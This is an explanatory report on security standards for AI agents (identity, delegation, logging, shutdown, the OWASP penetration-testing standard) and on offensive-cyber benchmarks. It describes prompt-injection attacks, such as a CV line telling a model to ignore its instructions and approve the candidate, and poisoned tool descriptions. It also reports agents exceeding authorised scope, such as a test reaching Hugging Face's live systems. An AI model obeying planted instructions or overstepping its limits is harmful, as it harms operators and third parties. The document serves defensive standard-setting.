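# Security Standards for AI Agents and Realistic Benchmarks of Offensive Cyber Capability

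## What AI agents, cyber attacks and security standards are

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal. People use agents to write programs, answer email and manage databases, and for that work an agent needs logins and the ability to run commands. Intruders need much the same access, so outsiders can turn agents against their owners, and a capable agent can itself break into computer networks. Security standards and benchmarks both address these risks. Standards are published requirements against which someone can check an agent or the organisation that runs it. Benchmarks are tests that measure how well agents carry out attacks, ideally under conditions close to those of real intrusions.

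### The parts of an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. On its own, it can only reply with text. The scaffold is ordinary software that runs in a loop. It passes the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far, and passes everything back to the model for the next step. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines agents in nearly the same way. It adds that a larger system may contain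 several sub-agents, with more software to coordinate them.

AI agents can also rely on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other systems require before accepting a request. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* lists several kinds, including service accounts (logins that belong to a program, not a person), API keys (secret strings that one program sends another with each request) and permissions that a user has delegated. Anyone who controls the agent gains the access these credentials provide. Siddik (2026), in the research review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, argues that this makes what a model can do in one exchange less important than what happens once it keeps a memory, reads material from strangers and can reach credentials and network connections.

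Writing rules for agents is harder than writing them for ordinary software, partly because agents are less predictable. Most programs do the same thing each time they get the same input. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so an agent given the same task twice may take different steps and get different results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, ran agents repeatedly on the same hacking tasks and found that their results varied between runs. Passing a security check once is therefore weak evidence that an agent will pass it again.

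The other difference is that an agent reads instructions and data as one stream, so it may follow instructions hidden in the data. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may obey the hidden line. This technique is called prompt injection, and an agent that follows the attacker's instructions as a result has been hijacked.

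Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited through SQL injection. Engineers fixed it by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that language models will ever get as complete a fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or label outside text as data. Both measures make hijacking less likely but don't remove the risk, so David C advises designers to use ordinary code outside the model to set firm limits on what the system can do.

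### How an intrusion unfolds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day (some researchers write "one-day") is already public, and it stays useful to attackers until owners install the fix. The distinction matters a lot when the attacker is an AI. In an early experiment that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical N-days when it had their public descriptions, and 7% when it did not. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap shows how much a published description can help an attacker.

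An attack usually involves more than exploiting one flaw. Intruders begin with reconnaissance, which means looking at what the target exposes to the internet, such as websites, login pages and forgotten test servers. In Liu and colleagues' example, a crawler (a program that follows links and tries addresses) finds a page that the site's developers left reachable.

Next comes the foothold, the attacker's first working access inside the network. An attacker may need more than one. In July 2024 CISA (2024) described how its own red team, staff who attack an organisation with permission to test it, had broken into a US federal agency. The team got in through an N-day in an unpatched web server and took over the whole section of the network around it. It could get no further because it lacked credentials for the agency's Windows machines, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as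 part of its red team program*. It reached those machines through a phishing attack, a deceptive message to staff, which it had been running at the same time.

According to CISA, intruders can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary employee's access, but they usually need higher permissions to achieve their aims. Gaining those permissions is called privilege escalation. The red team did it by finding administrator credentials on the Windows network. The credentials let it move from one machine to another, which is called lateral movement, until it achieved its objective of controlling the systems that the rest of the agency's computing depended on. At this point, a real attacker would copy files to steal them or lock them to extort money. The agency did not notice the intrusion for five months.

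MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, sorted by the attacker's aim. Besides the stages above, the catalogue includes hiding from defenders and keeping a foothold. Attackers pursue several of these aims at once and return to earlier ones. The red team's first way in was not useful, and the intrusion succeeded because the team had another.

Tests of AI agents vary widely in how much of this process they reproduce. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The solver exploits a flaw to recover a hidden string, the flag, which a computer can check instantly. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 40 such tasks. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built to be attacked, in which an agent must find its own way from one machine to the next. Liu and colleagues built eight ranges with 156 internal machines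 in all, and added decoys and defensive software to some. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has a range called *The Last Ones* that takes 32 steps to complete. Ranges cost more to build and are harder to score than CTFs, but they can test whether an agent that has gained initial access to a network can use it to continue the attack.

### Standards, guidance, laws and benchmarks

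A standard sets out requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether a product or organisation meets them. Standards bodies issue these documents, usually through committees that include companies and governments. For example, ETSI, a European standards body, issued TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The specific safeguards that a standard asks for are called controls. Examples include limiting an agent's network access and applying least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs.

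Voluntary guidance, much of it written by government agencies, often recommends the same controls in less precise terms. The NIST, NSA and CISA document, for example, recommends ten practices but doesn't require anyone to follow them. One is to limit an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible". An allowlist is a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. An auditor could hardly fail an organisation on "where possible", so a standard would have to define when the exception applies.

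Standards are usually voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer contract requires compliance. Legislatures make laws, and courts enforce them. In the United States, the president also issues executive orders, which mainly direct federal agencies and do not themselves create law, according to JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order*.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. It imposes no requirements, and anyone can publish one. Liu and colleagues published theirs from Fudan University in Shanghai, and others come from companies and government institutes.

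On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent. The order adopts the existing definition of AI in the U.S. Code, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In the technology industry, superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

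The order also accounts for a change of name at NIST. Its centre for AI testing and standards began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both abbreviations still appear on the centre's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and refer to the same body. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do, including in cybersecurity.

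### Three roles of an agent in security

An agent can itself be the target of an attack. The attacker wants whatever the agent can reach, and prompt injection is a low-effort way to get it. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst case, which is that a hijacked agent does as much damage as an attacker with direct access to its tools.

An agent can also work with permission. It may defend a system by looking for flaws and studying suspicious activity, or attack one in a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. Written rules of engagement set out what the attacker may touch and do. Its commands may be identical to a criminal's, and the only difference is the owner's consent, which software has trouble detecting. Siddik describes commercial safety filters that blocked people investigating a break-in from analysing the attack code, because the filters could not tell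 an investigation from misuse.

Finally, an agent can cause an intrusion that nobody authorised, as when an OpenAI test in July 2026 reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The definition excludes hijacked agents, because they act on an attacker's instructions.

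One agent can take on all three roles while a company uses it to test its network. If the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and follows them, it is a victim. If it follows a promising connection into a supplier's network without being told to, it is an intruder. The two cases have different causes, and different people are responsible for the damage, but least privilege would have limited the harm in both.

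### Why standards and benchmarks need each other

How strong a security control must be depends on who will try to get past it. The American guidance tells organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", but it takes measurement to establish how frequently, and against which defences. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model in the company's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin once an attacker is inside a network, and 46.3% when it received more concrete hints. Figures like these can help set requirements for internal defences, but they go out of date quickly. Siddik cites results from AISI in which success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years, so a control that was ample when a committee began drafting a standard may be weak by the time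 the standard is published. A US executive order of June 2026 directs three departments to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Benchmarks also depend on security standards, because a benchmark run sets a capable attacker to work. Testers may even remove protections first. OpenAI ran its test of maximum cyber capability without the filters that screen its public products for misuse. Siddik concludes that the test environment is part of the security boundary, and that a benchmark score does not measure how well that boundary holds. Even a well-contained run can produce something dangerous. In tests by Liu and colleagues on an artificial range, agents went beyond the flaws that the benchmark covered and found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular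 image-generation program, that allows an attacker to write files where they do not belong. Testers therefore need network limits, monitoring and a quick way to stop an agent as much as any business does. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

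## Deciding what a security standard for AI agents must cover

Most of today's security standards were written for two kinds of user, a person who keeps the same account for years and works at human speed, and an ordinary program that does what its developers wrote. An AI agent logs in as they do, but it works out its own steps from a broad instruction and can take them much faster than a person. Someone drafting a standard for agents has to find the older rules that depend on the user being a person or a predictable program, and decide what to require instead. This has to be done in nine areas, from identity to updates that change how an agent behaves.

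### Identity and credentials

Identity and access management covers how systems establish who is making a request and what they may do. Its older rules assume that each account represents one person, an assumption that fits agents badly. According to *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, agents may exist only briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once.

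People often share their own login with an agent. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe this as a common pattern and a bad idea in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026. If the agent deletes a database, the log attributes the deletion to the employee, who may be unable to prove otherwise. The same happens when an agent runs on someone's laptop under that person's account. A standard should therefore require each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, with a recorded link to the person or system that operates it.

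A standard must also define what counts as one agent. This question came up in November 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If an agent starts a subagent to do part of a job, a service may be able to tell which product is calling but not which copy, and an investigator would need to know the copy. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to the digital signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation.

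Credentials raise a similar problem because many developers give an agent an API key that works for months, which is the quickest way to get it running. Such a key doesn't verify who is using it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that these keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token is safer because it is a digital pass that names the service it is for and expires soon after the task.

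Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) deals with this by having the agent sign each request with a secret key that it never sends. The service rejects any token that arrives without a matching signature. All of this technology already exists, so a standard can require it now.

Identifying agents also reduces privacy. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services receive the same identifier, someone could combine their records and learn about both the condition and the interview. An airline needs to know that the agent has permission to book, but it may not need to know much about why the person is traveling. The requirement should let the operator trace an agent to a person after an incident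 without revealing that link to every service the agent contacts.

### Delegated authority and least privilege

Knowing which agent is making a request does not establish whether it is allowed to do what it requests. Identity is a better guide to permission in ordinary software, because the person who logged in also chooses each action. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, was designed to let a person authorise an app to act for them. The user approves one kind of access, such as reading a calendar, and a server issues the app a token for it, so the app never sees the user's password. An agent's user, however, often approves only a goal, such as arranging a trip. The agent then chooses the actions and may pass part of the job to another agent the user has never heard of.

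In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an agent could prove that it has authority for a specific action. Two additions to OAuth offer part of an answer. Rich Authorization Requests let software request a precisely described permission, such as paying one hotel up to a set amount. Transaction Tokens, which engineers are still developing, would carry the details of the original approval from system to system, so that authority narrows as agents pass it on. A standard could require operators to record who delegated what, to which agent and until when, and could forbid agents to pass on more authority than they received.

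Even with good records, an agent can drift away from what its user meant. A reader who commented on NIST's August post pointed out that this can happen while every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. A standard could name the few actions that always need a person's approval and set fixed limits for the rest. Asking for approval at every step is a poor remedy, because users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. Criminals already exploit people's impatience by sending them login prompts until they approve one.

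Those limits are hard to choose. Least privilege works well when an administrator knows what a job involves, as with a payroll clerk who needs the same payroll system from one year to the next. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Administrators may be tempted to grant too much access, and NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools and delete whole datasets. A standard can require that an agent start with no permissions, receive them when a task begins and lose them when it ends.

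Tight permissions do not help much if the surrounding network is poorly maintained. NIST also warns that an agent under strict limits may gain unauthorized access by exploiting a vulnerability or by finding forgotten credentials, as CISA's red team did. The requirement should therefore also cover the systems an agent can reach, and the operator should have to search them for forgotten credentials.

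An agent with permission to read several files might reveal sensitive information by combining them, even if no single file is secret. For example, a travel calendar, a list of meeting rooms and a directory of outside lawyers might together reveal a planned merger. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of such a combined answer and whether the user should see it, which no simple rule on access to single files will settle.

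### Untrusted content, tools and other agents

Unlike older software, language models cannot reliably keep instructions apart from data, so no supplier can honestly promise that its agent will never follow planted instructions. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, compares the problem to face recognition. Designers of face recognition systems expect people to try to fool the camera, and they add several layers of protection because no single one is enough. For an agent, the most dependable layer is a firm limit set outside the model, as David C recommends.

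Such a limit works better if the scaffold tracks where each piece of text came from. Booth and colleagues list this tracking among the areas for NIST to explore. For example, once an agent has read an email from a stranger, the scaffold could refuse to send company files to any outside address until a person approves. A standard can require both the tracking and the refusal, and an auditor can check them without understanding the model. Measuring how often attackers succeed in hijacking the model takes a separate kind of test.

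Tools bring in untrusted material too. Supply-chain rules usually require a company to list the software it depends on and check each item before installation, but an agent can discover new tools while it works, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The model also reads each tool's description, so a malicious supplier can hide instructions there.

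*Response to NIST Request for Information*, which NIST received in 2026, describes a tool package called postmark-mcp in which a single line of malicious code sent thousands of emails a day to an outsider, affecting about 300 organisations. A supplier could add a line like that in any update, so approving a tool once is not enough. A standard should limit agents to approved tools in fixed versions, and require fresh approval when a tool's code or description changes. It should also stop tools from using an agent to ask people for their passwords. MCP has a feature for requesting more information from a user, and the MCP documentation warns against using it for sensitive information.

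Communication between agents combines several of these problems. A program that receives data in a fixed format from another ordinary program mainly has to check that the sender is genuine. Agents can send each other requests in plain language, and a hijacked agent would still pass that check because its identity is genuine. A receiving agent should therefore treat messages from other agents as untrusted, and software outside the model should check who authorized each request. This is hardest between companies, because each one relies on the other's staff, servers and key management. The first stage of NIST's identity project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

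### Logs, shutdown and updates

A traditional log records which account did what and when. For an agent, investigators also need to know what the person asked it to do. Two industry coalitions told NIST they want durable logs that distinguish a human's intent from the agent's execution, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A useful record would include the request, which copy of the agent acted, the authority it used, the material it had read and the tools it called. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their own intent. A model's explanation of its actions is only more output from the same model, so an auditor should check it against the record of what the agent did. The operator should keep that record where the agent cannot change it.

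Stopping an agent takes more than disabling its account, because it may have started subagents or queued jobs, and its tokens may still work elsewhere. Many services check a token without contacting the server that issued it, so a cancelled token can remain usable until it expires. If a token lasts an hour, the agent, or anyone who has stolen the token, could keep acting for up to an hour after the operator presses stop. A standard should set a maximum time for stopping everything the agent has started, which also limits how long its tokens may last. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October include shutting down undesired activity, but a standard would need to add the deadline and regular shutdown drills.

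Updates are the last of the nine matters. Companies usually retest a program when its code changes. An agent's behaviour can also change while the customer's code stays the same, such as when its supplier replaces the model, someone edits its standing instructions, or it gains a tool or stores a new note in its memory. A standard should count all of these as changes and require new tests before the agent gets its permissions back. The Coalition for Secure AI's proposal gives operators a way to enforce this for code and models. Because the agent's identity depends on the signature of both, an agent with a new model would not match the old identity, and services could refuse the agent until the operator had approved the change. Memory changes too often for that method, so the standard would have to handle it separately, perhaps by restricting which sources can write to it.

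### Where the standards bodies stand in late 2026

In January 2026 NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, asked the public for information on securing agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the questions covered weaknesses specific to agents, human oversight, secure development and monitoring. In February the centre launched a wider programme to produce voluntary guidelines. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agent identity and security testing.

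In the concept paper on identity, published the same month, Booth and colleagues proposed a laboratory project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents inside companies, using products already on sale. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 responses, but the project was still at the planning stage in November. NIST has published two blog posts in the meantime. The August post dealt mainly with bad habits, and the October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), gave principles for designing identity systems. The posts may shape a later standard, but they are not standards that anyone can be audited against.

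NIST's control overlays should eventually be more useful to auditors. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must apply to their computer systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. When NIST updated the list on 20 October, it had posted an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

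A draft on terminology is further along. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes defences. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, and the public can comment until 18 December. It gives people writing standards the shared names they need for the attacks they want to prevent, but it contains no requirements for companies.

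On 1 May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026). It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* covers weaknesses in agents, threats to them and risks from their behaviour, including risks from components and from connections to other systems. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Simpler software may be safer, and some tasks are not worth doing.

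The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 security researchers worked on the list, according to *Response to NIST Request for Information*, and they ranked the hijacking of an agent's goal as the top risk. Three of the top four risks involve identities, tools or delegated trust. The list is useful for finding gaps in a draft standard, but someone still has to turn each risk into a requirement. OWASP has a separate standard for autonomous penetration testing.

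Two IETF working groups, OAuth and WIMSE (which covers the identity of running software), discussed agents in November. A "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT dealt with tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. The IETF often uses such sessions to judge whether a topic deserves a working group. Sharif has submitted an individual proposal, known as an Internet-Draft, that would add a layer for agents on top of existing identity standards. Such drafts have no official standing until the IETF adopts them.

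Two finished standards cover AI more generally. ETSI's TS 104 223 includes requirements on supply chains, monitoring and updates. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, describes how an organisation can set up a system for managing its use of AI. A company could meet it without having worked out, for example, how quickly it can stop an agent. A commenter on NIST's August post wrote that ISO and others are also working on standards for agent "harnesses", another word for scaffolds.

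| Body and text | Matters covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | Identity, delegation, least privilege, untrusted content, logging | Draft, comments closed |
| NIST control overlays for agents | To be decided | Proposed, no agent draft |
| NIST attack taxonomy (Hamin) | Names for attacks and defences | Draft, open for comment |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Logging, shutdown | Voluntary |
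| Six-agency guidance (ASD's ACSC) | Components, connections, agent behaviour | Voluntary |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Untrusted content, identity, tools, delegation | Voluntary |
| IETF OAuth 2.0 | Delegation | Voluntary |
| IETF work on agents | Identity, delegation, logging | Draft or under discussion |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Supply chain, monitoring, updates (AI in general) | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI within an organisation | Voluntary |
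| Coalition for Secure AI paper | Identity, updates | Voluntary |

None of these texts is binding on companies in general, but Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand. Communication between agents is the least developed of the nine matters. NIST has proposed an overlay for groups of agents, but companies are already connecting agents to one another without it.

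### An example: an agent that isolates machines

A company whose security software produces more alerts than its staff can read might set up an agent to sort (or "triage") them. The agent reads each alert, looks up related records and decides whether the alert is harmless. If a computer seems to be under an intruder's control, the agent can isolate it from the rest of the network. Booth and colleagues include security agents among the possible subjects for NIST's project, and note that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk.

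Speed is a good reason to let the agent act on its own. In December CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*), and an agent can isolate a laptop at three in the morning without waking anyone. But an attacker can write some of the text that appears in alerts, such as file names and email subject lines. Instructions planted there might cause the agent to dismiss a real alert or isolate the server that takes the company's orders.

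Five requirements would deal with much of this. The numbers are examples, and a company would set its own.

1. **The agent uses its own credentials, which expire within five minutes and work only with the alert system and the isolation tool.** The auditor lists every account that isolated a machine in the past month and confirms that the agent never used a person's account. The auditor then tries an expired credential, and tries a valid one on the company's email system. Both attempts must fail.

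2. **The agent may isolate up to ten laptops an hour, but a person must approve the isolation of any server.** Software outside the model enforces both limits. On a test network, the auditor uses the agent's credentials to send requests straight to the isolation tool, first for a server and then for eleven laptops. The tool must refuse the server and the eleventh laptop. The model takes no part in this check, so the result should be the same every time.

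3. **The agent cannot close a serious alert without a person's approval, whatever the alert contains.** The auditor plants instructions in 50 test alerts, runs the agent on them and confirms that none of the serious ones closes without approval. The company repeats the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

4. **For every isolation, the company keeps a record of the alert, the evidence that the agent read, the model version and the rule or person that allowed the action.** The auditor picks 20 isolations from the network equipment's own records and looks for each one in the agent's log. Starting from the agent's log would miss any action that the log left out. The auditor also tries to delete an entry with the agent's credentials, and must fail.

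5. **The analyst on duty can stop the agent within five minutes and reconnect any machine it has isolated.** The auditor starts an unannounced drill while the agent has several isolations waiting. The clock stops when the last of its activity ends and its credentials no longer work.

The third check is too short to prove much about a model. An agent that resists all 50 planted instructions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can send hundreds of emails would probably find a weakness of that size. The requirement therefore relies on software that blocks the closure, and the test checks whether the block works.

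An agent could meet all five requirements and still isolate ten healthy laptops every hour, all night. The company also needs to measure how often the agent is wrong and decide how many mistakes it will accept in return for speed. A security standard can require the measurement, but it can't set one acceptable error rate for every company.

### Extending old standards or writing new ones

Fisher and Galluzzo want to build on existing identity standards. They think most problems with agents come from faults that security staff have fought for decades, such as shared passwords and permanent keys. OAuth already handles delegation, and a framework called SPIFFE issues identities to running programs. Developers know these standards, and many products support them. MCP already relies mainly on OAuth to authorise agents, so a new system would have to replace what people have just built.

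Some readers who commented on the August post were not convinced. One argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does once it gets there. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies proposed checking each consequential action before it happens, and refusing it if the system cannot establish the agent's authority. A commenter from Hushmesh, which works on an alternative, argued that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the staff and servers of the organisation behind it. Existing protocols do not give outsiders information about either. Several of these critics have products to promote, though their objections may still be valid.

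Others take positions in between. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed control than today's identity systems deliver. It describes these systems as still maturing in their use and deployment, so part of the gap may close as companies adopt what already exists. South, the lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, says that resources are available for today's agents but that highly autonomous ones pose unsolved problems, including how to control access on a large scale.

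Extending existing standards looks like the better choice for an agent that works inside one company. Those standards and ordinary software can provide everything the alert-triage example needs. The critics are more persuasive about agents that cross from one organisation to another, a case that NIST's project leaves for later. They are also right that no identity standard can determine whether an action serves the user's purpose. That requires a check on the action itself, which can be added to OAuth without replacing it. NIST's laboratory project could have tested some of these claims, but it has not started.

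### Detailed rules or stated outcomes

A standard can set a detailed rule, such as "Credentials must expire within five minutes," or it can require an outcome, such as "A stolen credential must be useless to the thief," and let companies choose the method. An auditor can check the detailed rule quickly, and a small company knows how to comply. But a company could comply with five-minute credentials that open every system it owns. The outcome requirement would rule that out, and it would still make sense if a better technology replaced tokens. However, proving that a company meets it takes more skill, and two auditors might disagree about what counts as proof.

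Both approaches have supporters among the bodies working on agents. NIST describes its overlays as focused on implementation, and ISACA, a professional association for auditors, includes a checklist of secure settings in its *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026). The October incident practices focus more on outcomes. NIST, NSA and CISA linked them to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists results for an organisation to achieve, and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

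The speed of AI progress is a reason for a standard to specify outcomes rather than fixed limits. A five-minute limit for stopping an agent may seem strict now and much too slow after another generation of models. However, a required outcome without a test is close to the "where possible" wording of voluntary guidance, and a company can always argue that it has done enough.

A standard can set detailed rules for some requirements and outcomes for others. Detailed rules suit credential limits and lists of approved tools, because ordinary software can enforce them. Resistance to hijacking depends on the model, so the standard should state the required outcome, the number of trials and the allowed failure rate. Numbers that are likely to go out of date could go in a separate guide, which a standards body can revise without reopening the whole standard. NIST plans to publish a practice guide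 with worked examples from its identity project, and that guide could hold the numbers for credentials and delegation.

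## Writing rules for agents that are authorised to attack

A penetration-testing agent has to exploit vulnerabilities, so a rule that forbids exploitation would make it useless. Only the owner's consent separates its work from a criminal's, and that consent covers particular machines, times and kinds of attack. Sending a command to the wrong address can therefore be a crime, even during a paid test.

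Human testers work under the same limits, but they can notice another company's logo on a login page and phone the client before going further. Older scanning software carries less risk. Astra Security, which sells autonomous penetration tests, points out that a scanner only runs what someone tells it to run. An agent chooses its own steps, partly based on text it finds on the target, so someone has to turn the client's permission into limits that software can enforce before each step.

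### The OWASP standard

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS), first published in April 2026, is an attempt to write those limits down. It covers whole platforms, meaning the agent together with the software and staff that control it. A company can apply it to products it sells or tools it builds for itself. Older guides already explain how to look for vulnerabilities, so APTS deals only with the problems that autonomy adds. In late November OWASP still listed it as version 0.1.0.

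The standard has 173 requirements in three cumulative tiers, according to OWASP's *APTS* overview. The 72 requirements in Tier 1 are meant to ensure that a platform stays within scope, stops immediately when told to and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, mainly so that outsiders can check the logs and findings. Tier 3 adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous platforms.

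The final step, to Tier 3, is smaller than it looks because OWASP marks 13 of the 16 requirements it adds as SHOULD, while every Tier 1 requirement is a MUST. In standards, SHOULD normally means that an organisation may depart from the text if it has a good reason. The 13 include a record complete enough to reconstruct the whole test and findings that an independent party can reproduce, so two platforms might both claim Tier 3 and differ on both points.

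The requirements fall into eight domains. The table gives one requirement from each and a failure that it is meant to prevent.

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope Enforcement | 26 | SE-004: handle time limits and time zones | The agent attacks a shop's website at noon because its clock is set to another country's night |
| Safety Controls | 20 | SC-020: enforce a list of allowed actions outside the model | A hijacked model runs a command that deletes files |
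| Human Oversight | 19 | HO-010: have a person decide before any irreversible action | The agent overwrites a customer database to prove that it can |
| Graduated Autonomy | 28 | AL-025: authorise each change in the level of autonomy | A supervised test becomes an unsupervised one without anyone's approval |
| Auditability | 20 | AR-017: retest safety controls after updates | A new version breaks the stop button, and the operator learns this in an emergency |
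| Manipulation Resistance | 23 | MR-005: detect and reject claims of authority | A web page claims to speak for the client and offers the agent a new target |
| Supply Chain Trust | 22 | TP-017: keep clients and engagements apart | One client's passwords appear in another client's report |
| Reporting | 15 | RP-008: disclose which vulnerabilities the test covered | The client takes a short report as proof of safety, although the agent never looked for whole classes of flaw |

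Many of these requirements follow from MR-023, which requires designers to treat the running agent as an untrusted component. This is especially important in penetration testing, because much of what the agent reads comes from systems that may be hostile. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned critique of the standard, describes how a target could feed the agent false facts about the network, which the agent would store and use to plan later steps. Limits enforced outside the model should hold even if this happens.

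### Levels of autonomy

APTS also has four levels of autonomy, which describe how much an agent may do before a person steps in. At L1 (Assisted), a person chooses the target and the technique, and the agent carries out only that technique. At L2 (Supervised), the agent can link several steps within one phase, such as reconnaissance, but it needs approval before it exploits what it has found. At L3 (Semi-Autonomous), the agent can run a complete attack without asking, within boundaries set beforehand. At L4 (Autonomous), the agent runs campaigns against many targets and looks for new ones, while a person reads periodic summaries.

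The right level depends on what the agent might damage. Under SE-005, clients classify their systems as critical, production, non-production or unknown. Astra Security recommends using these categories to set a minimum tier and a maximum level for each system. For example, L3 might be acceptable for a copy of a website that no customer uses, but reckless for a live payment system.

L4 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the standard. AL-020 describes an agent that discovers targets and adjusts its scope as it goes, whereas MR-012 requires a scope that the agent cannot change. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* argues that APTS demands both freedom and constraint without explaining how to combine them. An agent can have both if finding a target and getting permission to attack it are separate steps. The agent could report a new server, and software outside the model could check it against a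 list of systems that the client has already approved. If the server is not on the list, a person decides. MR-012 is a MUST from Tier 1 upwards and AL-020 is only a SHOULD, so the fixed scope ought to take precedence where they conflict.

A single scale of autonomy also leaves out risks that have little to do with autonomy. For example, a tool that a person controls at every step can still send a client's secrets to an outside service. Securify's *COAST*, another classification for security tools, has separate scales for autonomy, audit logging and data handling.

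### When a test reaches a supplier

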